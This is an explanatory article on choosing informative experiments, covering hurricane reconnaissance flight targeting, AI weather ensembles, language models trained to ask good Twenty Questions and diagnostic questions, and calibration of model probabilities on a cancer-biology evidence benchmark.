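Call the forecast quantity J (here, the storm's position along the coast) and the measurement y. Each member has a value for both, so we can calculate how they vary together. The measurement is expected to reduce the variance of J by

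cov(J, y)² / (var(y) + σ²),

where σ is the instrument's error. Torn (2015), in *Application of HWRF ensemble forecasts for prediction and observation targeting*, proposed using estimates of this kind to design flight tracks. The formula doesn't contain the reading itself. If J and y follow a joint normal distribution, every reading narrows the forecast by the same amount, as in the simple linear model for sensors, so planners can do the calculation before the aircraft takes off.

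Suppose the members' positions have a standard deviation of 200 km and a correlation of 0.5 with a near-perfect measurement. The measurement removes 0.5², or a quarter, of the variance. This reduces the standard deviation to 200 × √0.75 = 173 km and gives an information gain of ½ log₂(1/0.75), or about 0.2 bits.

Real instruments do worse. The next table uses the wind errors that the US global forecast model assigns to its instruments, as listed in *Impacts of Assimilating Additional Reconnaissance Data on Operational GFS Tropical Cyclone Forecasts* (Sippel, Wu and colleagues, 2022). The spreads and correlations are invented.

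| Wind measurement | Spread among members | Correlation with storm position | Assigned error | Position spread afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-perfect instrument | 3 m/s | 0.5 | 0 | 173 km |
| Dropsonde | 3 m/s | 0.5 | 2.4 m/s | 184 km |
| Sensor on the aircraft | 3 m/s | 0.5 | 5.5 m/s | 194 km |
| Dropsonde in a different area | 6 m/s | 0.2 | 2.4 m/s | 197 km |

The members disagree most about the wind at the location in the last row, but it is the worst place to measure because that wind has little to do with where the storm goes.

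Dropsondes that measure nearly the same thing are worth less together than the sum of their separate values. Suppose two near-perfect measurements each have a correlation of 0.5 with the storm's position. The second measurement reduces the spread in the predicted position from 173 km to only 172 km if its correlation with the first is 0.9, but to 141 km if the two are uncorrelated.

The correlations are uncertain because they come from a small sample. With 50 members, about one unrelated location in a thousand will have a correlation of 0.45 or more with the storm's position by chance. A planner who searches a whole ocean for the highest correlation will therefore sometimes send the jet to a location unrelated to the storm's position.

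### Ways to choose the track

The simplest method sends the aircraft where the members disagree most about the wind, which is the mistake described in the last row of the table. Etherton and co-authors compared this method with two more complex ones.

The ensemble transform Kalman filter (ETKF), introduced in 2001, applies the variance calculation to a whole set of dropsondes at once:

1. Run the ensemble to the time of the flight, then on to the time of the forecast that matters.
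2. For a candidate set of dropsondes, calculate how the members would have to be recombined to represent the uncertainty left after the measurements. This takes a table with one row and one column per member, instead of one for each of the model's millions of variables.
3. Apply the same recombination to the members at the later time, and record the remaining variance.
4. Repeat for other sets and fly the one that leaves the least.

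No new forecasts are needed. *Sparse Sensor Placement for Reducing Forecast Errors in Ensemble Kalman Filtering* (Saito and Kotsuki, 2026) adds one location at a time, because trying every possible set would take too long. The criteria it compares include maximising information about the atmosphere's state, which is Lindley's measure, and minimising the average variance of the forecast. In tests on a 40-variable toy atmosphere, minimising the variance reduced forecast errors most consistently. EPIG, in data labelling, is also based on choosing data for the predictions one needs.

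The other method uses an adjoint, a linearised version of the forecast model that runs backwards. It starts from an outcome, such as the storm's position on Friday, and calculates how much a small change in the wind at each place today would alter it. It doesn't show how uncertain today's wind is, so it can pick out places that aren't worth a visit because satellites or weather balloons already measure them well. Adjoints are also difficult to write and handle clouds and rain poorly, according to Torn's *Forecast sensitivity analysis*.

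Since 2019 the NHC has used ensemble sensitivity to plan flights, according to Torn's *Expansion of Ensemble-based Sensitivity to TC Hazard Forecasts* (2024). This method fits a straight line across the ensemble members to relate the wind at each place to the storm's later position. *Application of Ensemble Sensitivity for Hurricane Track Forecast Sensitivity and Flight Planning* (2025) covers 55 potential missions from 2019 to 2021. In most of them, the place with the most influence on the track was within 500 km of the storm's centre, often near a gap in the high-pressure ridge that steers Atlantic storms.

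The NHC's parent agency, the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA, 2024), describes the usual flight in its field plans as two rings around the storm, with dropsondes at 1.5 and 3 degrees from the centre, or about 170 and 330 km. If the sensitive region is usually that close, these fixed rings will sample much of it without any calculation. Targeting should then matter most when the important feature is farther away or the jet is short of time.

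### What the flights achieved

According to Sippel and colleagues, researchers found in 1996 that dropsondes had improved track forecasts by up to 30%, about as much as all other progress from 1970 to 1990. NOAA then bought the Gulfstream. A later evaluation of its flights found gains of up to 15%, and the median across studies from 1992 to 2019 was 7% to 8%. That median gain would reduce an average error of 200 km to about 185 km.

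NOAA's *Influences of upper tropospheric data* reports on the first two seasons of operational flights, 1997 and 1998. Researchers ran the same hurricane model without the dropsondes, with all of them, and with only the targeted ones. The table gives the average track error in kilometres over 16 to 18 forecasts.

| Hours ahead | No dropsondes | All dropsondes | Targeted dropsondes only |
|---|---|---|---|
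| 12 | 73 | 60 | 59 |
| 24 | 108 | 103 | 89 |
| 36 | 160 | 144 | 132 |
| 48 | 191 | 193 | 163 |

At 48 hours, the targeted dropsondes cut the error by 15%, while the full set didn't reduce it. By Good's theorem, extra data shouldn't hurt on average if the forecaster updates correctly. With so few forecasts, the difference could be luck, but an incorrect update is also a likely cause.

Forecasting centres add new measurements to a model's current state through data assimilation, an approximation of Bayes' rule with several known flaws. In *Large Forecast Degradations Due to Synoptic Surveillance*, Aberson examined forecasts from 2004 and 2005 that became much worse after surveillance flights, and traced the degradation to erroneous data or to the assimilation system. Sippel and colleagues report that the US global model treated each dropsonde as if it had fallen straight down, although a hurricane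 can carry one to the opposite side of the storm. To avoid the resulting errors, the model's operators discarded all dropsonde winds within at least 111 km of the centre.

In 2021 they reduced that distance to 55 km for hurricanes and also began using measurements taken on board the aircraft. In tests on past Atlantic storms, the added data, which the planes had already been collecting and transmitting, improved track forecasts four to five days ahead.

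Flights from 2018 to 2022 did better than the historical median. In Piper and Torn's *Comparison of 2018–22 Tropical Cyclone Track Forecasts*, forecasts that included the jet's data were up to 24% more accurate. The study compared forecasts made just after a flight with forecasts that had no recent flight (University at Albany, *New Study Shows Hurricane Hunter Flights Significantly Increase Forecast Accuracy*). But the NHC flies around storms that may hit land, and these may be easier or harder to forecast for other reasons, so I would trust a comparison more if it ran the same forecast twice, with and without the data.

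NOAA does this for atmospheric rivers, the long bands of moist air that bring heavy rain to the US West Coast. Aircraft have sampled them most winters since 2016. NOAA found that the flights of winter 2024 improved rainfall forecasts in the western United States by 1.6% to 3.2%, depending on the score and the amount of rain. The 2026 flights reduced errors in forecasts of moisture reaching the coast by roughly 4% to 7%. NOAA also reports a 17% drop in rainfall error, but only for one selected forecast and region in February 2026.

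In *Evaluation of 2026 AR Recon Observations*, Zheng (2026) reports that 75% of that winter's missions improved the model's starting state, 20% made little difference and 5% made it worse. Zheng attributes the bad cases to the assimilation system, which needs better estimates of how errors at different places are related, has a flawed ensemble, and treats all measurements as simultaneous.

Planners also can't always send the aircraft where the calculation recommends. *Application of Ensemble Sensitivity to AR Recon Operations* (Torn, 2025) describes one flight that the crew cancelled because of possible icing at its base, and another for which air traffic over the Gulf made it hard to draw a custom track. The forecast quantity also changes from case to case, so results are hard to compare. *Forecast-Ensemble-Based Active Binary-Threshold Query Design for Interval Data Assimilation* (2026)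 summarizes the wider literature, which Majumdar (2016) reviews in *A Review of Targeted Observations*. It says that targeted measurements can help, but the benefit depends strongly on the score, the instrument, the model, the assimilation system and the choice of cases.

### Clearing the coast

A better track forecast can save money because evacuation is expensive. WPLG Local 10's *New research reveals how hurricane hunters improve forecasts before and after landfall* (2026) puts the cost of evacuation at about $1 million per mile of coast and estimates that the flights save about $25 million per hurricane.

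The spread of the forecast matters as much as its centre. Suppose the storm's landfall has a standard deviation of 200 km around the forecast point on a straight coast, but an overconfident ensemble gives 100 km. The table shows the chance that the storm's centre comes ashore within 50 km of a town.

| Town's distance from the forecast landfall | With the correct spread (200 km) | With the overconfident spread (100 km) |
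|---|---|---|
| 0 km | 20% | 38% |
| 200 km | 12% | 6% |
| 300 km | 7% | 0.6% |

If evacuating a town costs a tenth of the loss it would prevent, officials should evacuate when the chance of a hit is above 10%, which is the harm threshold for letting people stay. With the correct spread, they would evacuate about 470 km of coast. The overconfident spread would reduce that to about 340 km and save about $80 million, but there would be a 15% chance of the storm coming ashore on one of the two strips they should have evacuated. The forecast point is the same in both cases, so checking it alone would not reveal the error.

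A genuine reduction in the spread saves less. If a flight narrows the spread from 200 km to 173 km, the stretch of coast to evacuate shrinks by about 20 km, which saves about $12 million. The flight also helps by shifting that stretch towards where the storm will probably land.

Real evacuation orders depend on more than the landfall point. Torn (2018) notes in *The Sensitivity of Hurricane Irma's Track Forecasts* that track errors for the 2017 storm were smaller than the historical average. Even so, uncertainty about the track three to five days before the Florida landfall strongly affected forecasts of wind and storm surge, the rise in sea level that a storm causes at the coast. Rain can also do much of its damage far inland. WPLG Local 10 describes a 2026 NOAA study of ten hurricanes, including Harvey and Florence, in which measurements over the ocean significantly improved rainfall forecasts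 after landfall.

### AI ensembles in 2025 and 2026

AI weather models learn from decades of past weather instead of solving the equations of the atmosphere. The NHC first used Google DeepMind's model in official forecasts in 2025. In *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*, Lowry (2026) reports that by early September 2026 the model had predicted storm tracks better than every other public model and the NHC itself. Meszaros (2026) writes in *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* that conventional models at first forecast that Hurricane Isaias would hit southeastern Louisiana, while DeepMind's forecast the western Florida Panhandle, where the storm made landfall in early October. The NHC's blend of several models was still better at forecasting the storm's strength.

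These systems can also produce ensembles. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) injects random noise into a neural network, which learns to turn the noise into a realistic range of outcomes. ECMWF's *Machine Learning Process for AIFS ENS* explains the training. ECMWF put the second version of this system into operation in May 2026. NOAA has run a 62-member ensemble that mixes AI and physics-based forecasts since December 2025, and DeepMind has an experimental 64-member ensemble.

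AI forecasts take little compute, so ensembles could be much larger, which would weaken the chance correlations. With 1,000 members, only one unrelated place in a thousand would have a correlation above about 0.10, compared with 0.45 for 50 members. But a larger ensemble is useful only if its members come from the right distribution.

Howard and Barnes (2026) tested this in *Do AI Forecast Ensembles Sample the Correct Conditional Distribution?* They trained a model to produce a 500-member ensemble forecast of weekly sea levels at eight tide gauges on the US East Coast. Its forecasts at each gauge were better than random draws from past years, but its forecasts of how the gauges vary together were worse than those draws. In a toy model of the atmosphere, the gap between the two kinds of skill persisted even with the equivalent of 170 years of training data. A physics-based ensemble showed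 only a small gap.

This matters for planning flights because the variance formula depends on covariances. If an ensemble has a correlation of 0.7 between a wind and the storm's position when the true figure is 0.5, planners will expect a perfect measurement of that wind to reduce the spread in position from 200 km to 143 km, but it will reduce it only to 173 km. An assimilation system that uses the same correlation will then produce an overconfident forecast. Howard and Barnes studied a small model of sea level, and their correlations are between places at the same time, so hurricane models may estimate correlations more accurately. Checking the track forecasts alone wouldn't show whether they do.

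AI models can also calculate sensitivities, since the software that trains a neural network can already trace an output back to its inputs. In *Machine Learning Forecast Sensitivity*, Doyle and Lloveras (2026) of the US Naval Research Laboratory's programme do this with GraphCast, an earlier DeepMind model. Across more than 100 cases, its sensitivities for forecasts of about two days correlate at 0.7 or higher with those from conventional adjoints. Unlike those from conventional adjoints, they also remain usable beyond ten days.

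Doyle and Lloveras traced the five-day forecast errors for Storm Pedro, which flooded parts of France in February 2026, back across the Atlantic. Their method starts from the difference between the forecast and what happened, so it can explain a failed forecast only afterwards, too late to plan that day's flight. Planning a flight would require tracing back a quantity available in advance, such as the forecast rainfall over France. They present the work as a way to inform future observation campaigns.

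Other AI models learn directly from measurements, which could make it easier to see what each measurement contributes. *Using data assimilation tools to dissect GraphDOP* (2025) applies the weather centres' standard sensitivity checks to a model trained only on observations. *WeatherNext 3* (2026) describes a DeepMind model that uses recent satellite data and can start a new forecast every hour instead of the usual every six hours. If such a model also took in dropsonde data as the instruments fell, planners could use measurements from the first half of a flight to choose the route for the second half.

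## Language models that choose which question to ask

When the source of information is a person, the experiment is a question and the result is the reply. A doctor taking a history has the same problem as the planner of a hurricane flight, but no weather model to supply the theories. Nobody has a list of everything a patient or a customer might mean, with a probability for each reply. A large language model can supply a rough version of that list, including possibilities that nobody wrote down in advance. It is a neural network that learns to continue text by giving a probability to every possible next word.

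Researchers mostly test the idea on Twenty Questions. One player thinks of an animal, a celebrity or an object, and the other has twenty yes-or-no questions to identify it. Twenty questions that each halve the remaining possibilities can distinguish about a million of them. But if the animal is equally likely to be any of 200, the opening question "Is it a koala?" has an EIG of only 0.05 bits.

### How BED-LLM builds its list of theories

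Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues (2025), in *BED-LLM*, built a world model out of a language model without any extra training. Each theory is a candidate for the hidden answer. Before every question, the method does the following:

1. **List candidates.** The language model reads the questions and replies so far and names about 15 varied candidates that fit. It names them in batches, because separate draws keep returning the same few names.
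2. **Drop contradictions.** For each candidate, the model estimates how probable every earlier reply would be if that candidate were right. If any reply gets less than 20%, the candidate goes. Candidates that survive from the previous turn stay on the list, and all of them get equal probability.
3. **Propose questions.** The model suggests 15 questions that would split the list roughly evenly.
4. **Score them.** For each question and each candidate, the model gives a probability to every possible reply. The EIG follows from these probabilities, as in BALD.
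5. **Ask** the question with the highest EIG, and add the reply to the history.

Choudhury and colleagues illustrate step 4 with invented numbers for a game in which the hidden person is a man born in the 20th century. The candidates include Barack Obama, Hugh Laurie and Elvis Presley.

| Proposed question | Entropy of the reply | Average entropy under each candidate (noise) | EIG |
|---|---|---|---|
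| Born in the 19th century? | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| An artist? | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.15 |
| European? | 0.97 | 0.17 | 0.80 |
| Prefers thrash metal to death metal? | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.01 |

The question about metal is like test C for the compound, because almost all the uncertainty about its reply is noise.

Step 2 is a crude substitute for Bayes' rule. Suppose one candidate gives each of three replies a probability of 95% and another gives each 25%. Bayes' rule would make the first candidate 55 times as probable as the second, but BED-LLM keeps them equal. A candidate that gives a single reply 15% is removed for the rest of the game, however well it fits the other replies, so one careless reply from the person can eliminate the right answer.

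### Which parts of the method matter

Choudhury and colleagues had each of six language models, including GPT-4o and several open models, play 100 games in each of three categories. A language model also answered the questions. The questioner never saw the list of possible targets. The table shows final success rates averaged over the six models. Each of the four middle rows shows a version of BED-LLM with one part changed.

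| How the question is chosen | Animals | Celebrities | Things |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompting for a good question | 36% | 28% | 27% |
| BED-LLM, but the model picks the best of the 15 questions by judgement | 50% | 35% | 30% |
| BED-LLM without dropping contradictions | 33% | 29% | 18% |
| BED-LLM, but with EIG computed from the model's guesses after each reply | 61% | 39% | 28% |
| BED-LLM without subtracting the noise | 76% | 55% | 42% |
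| BED-LLM | 86% | 74% | 52% |

Choudhury and colleagues report an average gain of 37.4 percentage points over plain prompting, though the figures in the table give 40. Subtracting the noise adds 13 points on average and uses only probabilities that the method has already computed. Earlier methods assumed that each candidate determines the reply, so they chose the question that split the candidates most evenly. That approach scored about the same as BED-LLM without the noise term.

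The second test was about taste in films, which has no short list of possible answers. Choudhury and colleagues turned the ratings of 200 real users into written profiles, and a language model played each user. The questioner asked five multiple-choice questions and recommended ten films, which the simulated user then scored from 1 to 5. BED-LLM scored higher than plain prompting, but by less than in Twenty Questions, and its advantage was clearest when different kinds of model played the questioner and the user. A version that ignored noise did no better than plain prompting.

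No people answered questions in either test. A language model playing a user replies promptly and consistently, and real people often don't.

### Whether a language model updates as a Bayesian would

The simplest design would skip steps 1 and 2 and ask the language model for its beliefs given the replies. This works badly, as the third row of the table shows. In one game, the replies had established that the person was male and known for civil rights, but GPT-4o-mini still listed Angela Davis and Rosa Parks among its candidates. In another, 200 separate draws clustered on a few famous people such as Vincent van Gogh, although many others fitted the replies.

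*Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) introduces a test for this kind of failure. It relies on the fact that a Bayesian cannot expect imagined data to move her forecast in a particular direction. Before testing the compound, the laboratory forecasts a 74% chance that A is positive. If it imagines running A once, its forecast of a positive on a second run is 87.8% after an imagined positive and 34.6% after an imagined negative. Weighted by the chances of those results, 0.74 and 0.26, the two forecasts average to 74% again. Statisticians call a sequence of forecasts with this property a martingale.

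To test language models, Falck and colleagues showed them, for example, 50 outcomes of a biased coin and let them generate more, so that each new forecast took in the model's own output. They compared the results with those of a proper Bayesian model:

- **Coin tosses:** over 25 generated outcomes, most models stayed within the expected range, with GPT-4 the main exception. Over 100, more of them drifted.
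- **Numbers from a bell curve:** every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed.
- **Short texts about patients' symptoms and diseases:** GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both failed.

Falck and colleagues also found that some models' uncertainty shrank more slowly with new data than it should. They concluded that learning from examples in the prompt is not Bayesian. They give the example of a drug trial that has results from 50 of its 100 patients. If the company used a language model to predict the other 50 results and decide whether to stop early, the decision could depend on the order in which the model predicted them. Separating noise from lack of knowledge requires the same martingale property, so an EIG computed from beliefs that violate it has no clear meaning.

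These were simple artificial data sets, and the models date from 2023 or earlier. Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that the violations rule out exact Bayesian prediction but argue that it is more useful to ask how much they worsen the forecasts. They measured a model's extra surprise, in bits, relative to the correct Bayesian forecast. For two Qwen2.5 models that had seen 256 symbols, the excess was 0.011 to 0.039 bits per prediction. The models' forecasts were also closer to the Bayesian ones than to simple observed frequencies, especially with few examples.

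The reply is less reassuring for short, varied histories. When the 7-billion-parameter model had to continue a series of number pairs related by a straight line, its penalty was 0.39 bits after 25 examples and 0.13 after 100. A game of Twenty Questions provides at most 20 answers, each to a different question, so the penalty there is probably closer to the higher figure. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) found that language models can update in an approximately Bayesian way, but that their updating gets worse over longer interactions.

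Reasoning at length may not help either. *Martingale Score* (2025) proposes checking whether a model's starting belief predicts how that belief will change during reasoning, which it would not do for a Bayesian. If beliefs that start high tend to end higher, the reasoning is entrenching them.

BED-LLM avoids much of this problem by using the language model for a narrower job, such as judging whether Hugh Laurie would count as European, which is close to a question of fact. Working out how probable Hugh Laurie is after seven replies requires a full update, which BED-LLM does outside the model, with the filter. The fourth row of the table shows the results of reversing the roles and starting from the replies. The two ways of calculating EIG, from the theories and from the results, no longer give the same value, because a language model gives different answers depending on which it produces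 first. The success rate across all the games fell from 71% to 42%, and the time taken for 100 animal games rose from two and a half hours to 41.

### Training a model to ask good questions

Even BED-LLM took more than five times as long as plain prompting, which finished the 100 animal games in 26 minutes. In 2026, two teams moved the calculation into training, as Deep Adaptive Design does for sensors, so that their language models learn to produce a good question directly.

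Hartmann, Harvey and colleagues (2026), in *Amortising Bayesian Experimental Design for Sequential Information Gathering in LLMs*, call their method ASIG. During training, the model proposes several questions for the same point in a game, and each gets a reward. Training then makes the better-rewarded questions more likely. One part of the reward is the EIG, calculated as in BED-LLM from the model's own candidates and probabilities. The other part is 5 points for naming the target and a loss of 1 for each question that doesn't. The model rarely guessed at first, so Hartmann and colleagues trained it on the second part alone for the first half of the run.

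ASIG more than doubled the success rate of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on animals and plants not seen in training. A 14-billion-parameter version gained only 4.2 and 1.8 points. Hartmann and colleagues have not yet separated the effect of expected information gain from the effect of the points for winning, so the Bayesian part may contribute little to the gains.

Kriz and colleagues made a different choice in October 2026. Their method, AR-BED (Amortized Reasoning for Bayesian Experimental Design), takes every probability in the reward from a source outside the model it trains. The theories are a fixed list of 200 animals, all equally likely at the start. A stronger model, GPT-5, judges how likely a "yes", "no" or "maybe" would be for each animal and any question. The reward for a question is

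Σᵢ wᵢ Σ_y pᵢ(y) log [pᵢ(y) / p̄(y)],

where wᵢ is the current probability of animal i, pᵢ(y) is GPT-5's probability of reply y if the animal is i, and p̄(y) is the average of pᵢ(y) over the animals, weighted by wᵢ. This is the EIG, and no sampling is necessary because the list is finite. After each reply, Bayes' rule updates the weights.

An outside source can cover possibilities that a small model would miss. The model's own list might leave out quokkas, for example, and would then give no credit to questions that separate them from other animals. An outside source also keeps the standard fixed. If the reward came from the model's own probabilities, each round of training would change both the questions and how they are scored, so a question's score could rise without the question getting any better. The outside source is needed only during training, and the trained model runs without the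 list or GPT-5.

Kriz and colleagues also compared rewarding a question for its expected information with rewarding it for the information in the actual reply. With 200 equally likely animals, "Is it a koala?" yields 7.6 bits if the answer is yes and almost none otherwise, so rewarding the actual information overrates lucky guesses. Rewarding expected information raised the success rate on animals from 34% to 43%. It also helped on plants and countries, but on celebrities the success rate fell from 23% to 17%.

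The trained model, the small Gemma-4-E4B, writes out its reasoning before each question, and the reward applies to both the reasoning and the question. Before training, reasoning lowered its success rate in all four categories: animals, plants, celebrities and countries. After training on animals alone, it beat the untrained model in all four. The test animals were not among the training targets, but they were on the list of 200 that defined the reward, so the other three categories are the fairer test. The error bars come from repeated games with one trained model, and a second training run could differ by more than they show.

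### Three verdicts on BED-LLM

In these later comparisons, BED-LLM looks much weaker than in its own paper. Hartmann and colleagues found it 25 to 36 times slower than their trained model. It beat ASIG in two of four settings, but with the 14-billion-parameter model on animals it did worse than plain prompting. Kriz and colleagues found it about 61 times slower per game than AR-BED (2,376 seconds against 39). BED-LLM did only slightly better than the untrained model with reasoning, and in some categories it did worse than the untrained model without reasoning.

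Kriz and colleagues suggest that a language model may represent the candidates and replies too poorly for BED-LLM to work well. For a small model, this may be part of the explanation but not all of it, because BED-LLM raised the success rate of the small Llama-3.1-8B on animals from 8% to 63% in the original tests. The teams also score games differently. Choudhury and colleagues count a game as won if the model's best guess after the last question is right, whereas the other two teams require it to name the target within the twenty questions. Hartmann and colleagues also used another programmer's reimplementation. The ranking of the three methods is therefore uncertain, but both later teams agree that BED-LLM is far slower than a trained model. All the questioners are small models or models from 2024, so the tests don't show how much the strongest models of late 2026 would gain.

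### A model that trained only on mammals

The outside source also determines what the model can learn. Kriz and colleagues trained one version with a list of 100 varied animals and another with a list of 100 mammals, and told both that the category was "animals". If half the animals on a list are mammals, asking "Is it a mammal?" gives one bit of information, the most a yes-or-no question can give. On the mammals-only list, the answer is always "yes", so the question gives no information and training discourages it.

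The model trained only on mammals found 17% of the test animals, compared with 41% for the model trained on the varied list. On animals that were not mammals, the mammals-only model did worse than the model with no training. It also did worse than the varied-list model on mammals, perhaps because a model learns about more features from a broader list. Its success rates on plants, celebrities and countries fell too.

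This is misspecification, since no theory on the list covers a frog. The reward was the correct EIG given the list, so the list's incompleteness could not show up in the calculation. Making the list longer helped less evenly. Going from 100 varied animals to 200 barely changed the result on animals (41% to 43%) but raised it on plants from 28% to 41%.

### Asking a question that pays off later

Kriz and colleagues' method can also reward a question for the information that later questions provide. They built a small artificial problem to test this, with 32 possible diseases and 25 tests. One test reveals which eight of the other 24 will be informative but gives no information about the disease.

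A model trained on immediate information avoided that test, while a model trained on two steps learned to start with it. After one test, the two-step model had a 3.1% chance of naming the disease, the same as a blind guess among 32, compared with 5.2% for the other model. After five tests, it had a 75% chance, compared with 30%. In ordinary Twenty Questions, training on two steps added only about 0.01 nats per question over three questions, compared with a typical gain of 0.33. Most games apparently offer few questions that become useful only later.

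### Medical interviews

Both teams tried their training methods on MediQ, a 2024 benchmark that simulates a consultation. The questioner sees part of a patient's record and a multiple-choice question, and can ask a simulated patient for more information.

Hartmann and colleagues used the models they had trained on general Twenty Questions. The 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 46.7% to 47.6%, and the share of cases in which it committed to a wrong answer fell from 36.1% to 33.4%. The 14-billion-parameter model's accuracy hardly changed (54.1% to 54.2%), and it committed to wrong answers slightly more often.

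Kriz and colleagues trained a new model to choose questions, using Twenty Questions games about diseases in dermatology, neurology and gastroenterology. In the test, the model asked five questions and GPT-5 played the patient. A separate copy of GPT-5 read the conversation and gave a probability to each of the four possible diagnoses. Only the questioner differed between the two columns.

| | Untrained questioner | AR-BED |
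|---|---|---|
| Dermatology, diagnoses not on the training list (95 cases) | 90.5% | 94.7% |
| Other specialties outside the training games (92 cases) | 84.8% | 90.2% |

The gains are four more correct diagnoses in dermatology and five in the other specialties. Each percentage has a standard error of 2 to 4 points, so either gain alone could be luck. However, the average probability that GPT-5 gave to the correct diagnosis also rose in both groups. Without a figure for GPT-5's accuracy before any questions, we can't tell how much of the 90% comes from the interview. The cases come from medical question sets, and the simulated patient quotes facts from the record word for word, so the test leaves out the vague or mistaken replies that make it difficult to take a real patient's history.

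The trained questioner gives no probability for any diagnosis, so a doctor deciding on treatment would have to rely on GPT-5's probabilities. In dermatology, GPT-5 was right in 94.7% of cases after AR-BED's questions but gave the correct diagnosis an average probability of only 79%. If GPT-5 were calibrated, that average would be at least the square of its accuracy, or about 90%. GPT-5 was therefore underconfident, and a doctor who took its probabilities literally would order some unnecessary tests.

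## Picking the next cancer-biology experiment with a calibrated model

Biologists have published the results of hundreds of thousands of experiments on cancer cells, so researchers can check a language model's probabilities against real outcomes. Edison Scientific, a San Francisco company that builds AI systems for research, did this in October 2026. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) tested two leading models, trained an open model to give better probabilities, and used the trained model to choose experiments.

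### Hypotheses with known answers

The EDB-Bio benchmark has 96,000 hypotheses for training and 6,000 for testing, all from three public datasets. Each hypothesis is a claim already tested by one particular experiment. The model doesn't see that experiment's result. It sees up to 16 other results, one at a time, and after each one it gives the probability that the hidden result supports the claim.

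| Data | Example of a hypothesis | What counts as support |
|---|---|---|
| Drug response (Tahoe-100M) | The drug encorafenib raises the activity of the gene LINC00342 in the cell line SNU-1 | A statistically significant change in the claimed direction, of at least +41% or −29% |
| Gene knockout (DepMap) | Cells of the mesothelioma line MERO25 need the gene DIS3L to grow | Disabling the gene does at least half as much damage as disabling a typical essential gene |
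| Genetic association (GWAS Catalog) | The T version of the DNA variant rs2238689 lowers a particular blood-fat ratio | A study finds the effect in the claimed direction, with a p-value below 5 in 100 million |

Roughly 60% of the results shown are related to the hypothesis, and the rest are unrelated controls. One claim was that the drug belumosudil lowers the activity of the gene SGMS2 in a line of bowel-cancer cells. Two of the seven results showed the drug raising the gene's activity in other cell lines, by 78% and 11%, and the other five showed no significant change. Given all seven results, one of the trained models gave the claim a 20% chance of being true. In the hidden experiment, the drug raised the gene's activity by 47%.

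### Scoring a probability

The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the claim holds and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. The 20% forecast for belumosudil scores 0.2² = 0.04, and it would have scored 0.8² = 0.64 if the claim had held. A forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25.

Ranking and calibration both contribute to a good Brier score. Igoe and colleagues measure ranking by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen supported hypothesis gets a higher probability than a randomly chosen unsupported one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Calibration error is the average gap between the stated probabilities and how often hypotheses with those probabilities turn out to be supported.

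A forecaster can be good at the first and bad at the second. Here are four invented forecasts:

| Hypothesis | Outcome | Forecast | Forecast with the odds multiplied by 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | supported | 30% | 79% |
| Q | supported | 20% | 69% |
| R | not supported | 10% | 50% |
| S | not supported | 5% | 32% |
| Brier score | | 0.29 | 0.12 |

The ranking is perfect in both columns, but the first set of forecasts does worse than a constant forecast of 50%. Its average forecast is 16%, although half the hypotheses are right.

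### Weighing evidence in decibans

Igoe and colleagues use the weight of evidence to show how a model handles each new result, which the Brier score doesn't do. The weight of evidence is the change in the logarithm of the odds, measured in decibans. Ten decibans multiply the odds by 10, and three roughly double them, for example raising a probability from 50% to 67%.

The unit comes from wartime codebreaking. Turing explains it in *The Applications of Probability to Cryptography* (2015), a Second World War paper that remained secret for decades, using made-up statistics about a man who may have died of heart failure. One man in five dies of heart failure, so the starting odds are 1 to 4, or −6 decibans. The man died in bed. Two-thirds of heart-failure victims do, compared with a quarter of other men, so this adds 4.3 decibans. His father died of heart failure, which adds 3.8, and his bedroom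 was on the ground floor, which adds 10. The total is 12.1 decibans, or odds of about 16 to 1. The addition is valid only if the three facts are independent once we know the cause of death.

For the compound, a negative result from test A is nine times as likely under T3 as under the other theories, so it adds 9.5 decibans to T3's starting value of −6. The total of 3.5 decibans corresponds to the 69% probability calculated earlier with Bayes' rule.

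I. J. Good, who proved the theorem about free evidence, was Turing's main statistical assistant in 1941. In *A. M. Turing's Statistical Work in World War II* (1979), Good judged that the smallest change in evidence that people can perceive is about a deciban or half a deciban. He also reports that Turing calculated the expected weight of evidence to evaluate a codebreaking procedure before using it, which was a way of scoring experiments about fifteen years before Lindley's.

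### Good rankings, poor probabilities

Igoe and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in late July 2026. They also tested Qwen3-30B-A3B, a smaller open model, and Ibis0, their name for three versions of it that they trained themselves. The figures are averages over the three datasets.

| Forecaster | Brier score | AUROC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 50% | 0.250 | 0.50 | 0 |
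| Qwen3, immediate answer | 0.334 | 0.66 | 0.31 |
| Qwen3, with reasoning | 0.297 | 0.70 | 0.27 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.288 | 0.74 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.277 | 0.75 | 0.24 |
| Ibis0, with reasoning | 0.207 | 0.73 | 0.03 |
| Ibis0, immediate answer | 0.193 | 0.77 | 0.03 |
| Ibis0, classifier | 0.177 | 0.82 | 0.07 |

Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol ranked the hypotheses much better than chance, but on average their Brier scores were worse than the score from always predicting 50%. Like the forecaster in the invented example, they gave probabilities that were too low.

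The way the benchmark was built probably explains much of this. In the raw drug and knockout data, only about one measurement in ten is positive, but Igoe and colleagues selected hypotheses so that half are supported. The standard prompts describe how each experiment works but don't mention this selection. A forecaster who assumes that one claim in ten holds starts with odds of 1 to 9, and must multiply its odds by 9 to correct for a benchmark where half the claims hold, as in the last column of the invented example. The genetic catalogue consists almost entirely of positive findings, and Opus 5's score of 0.202 there was the only case in which an untrained model beat the constant forecast.

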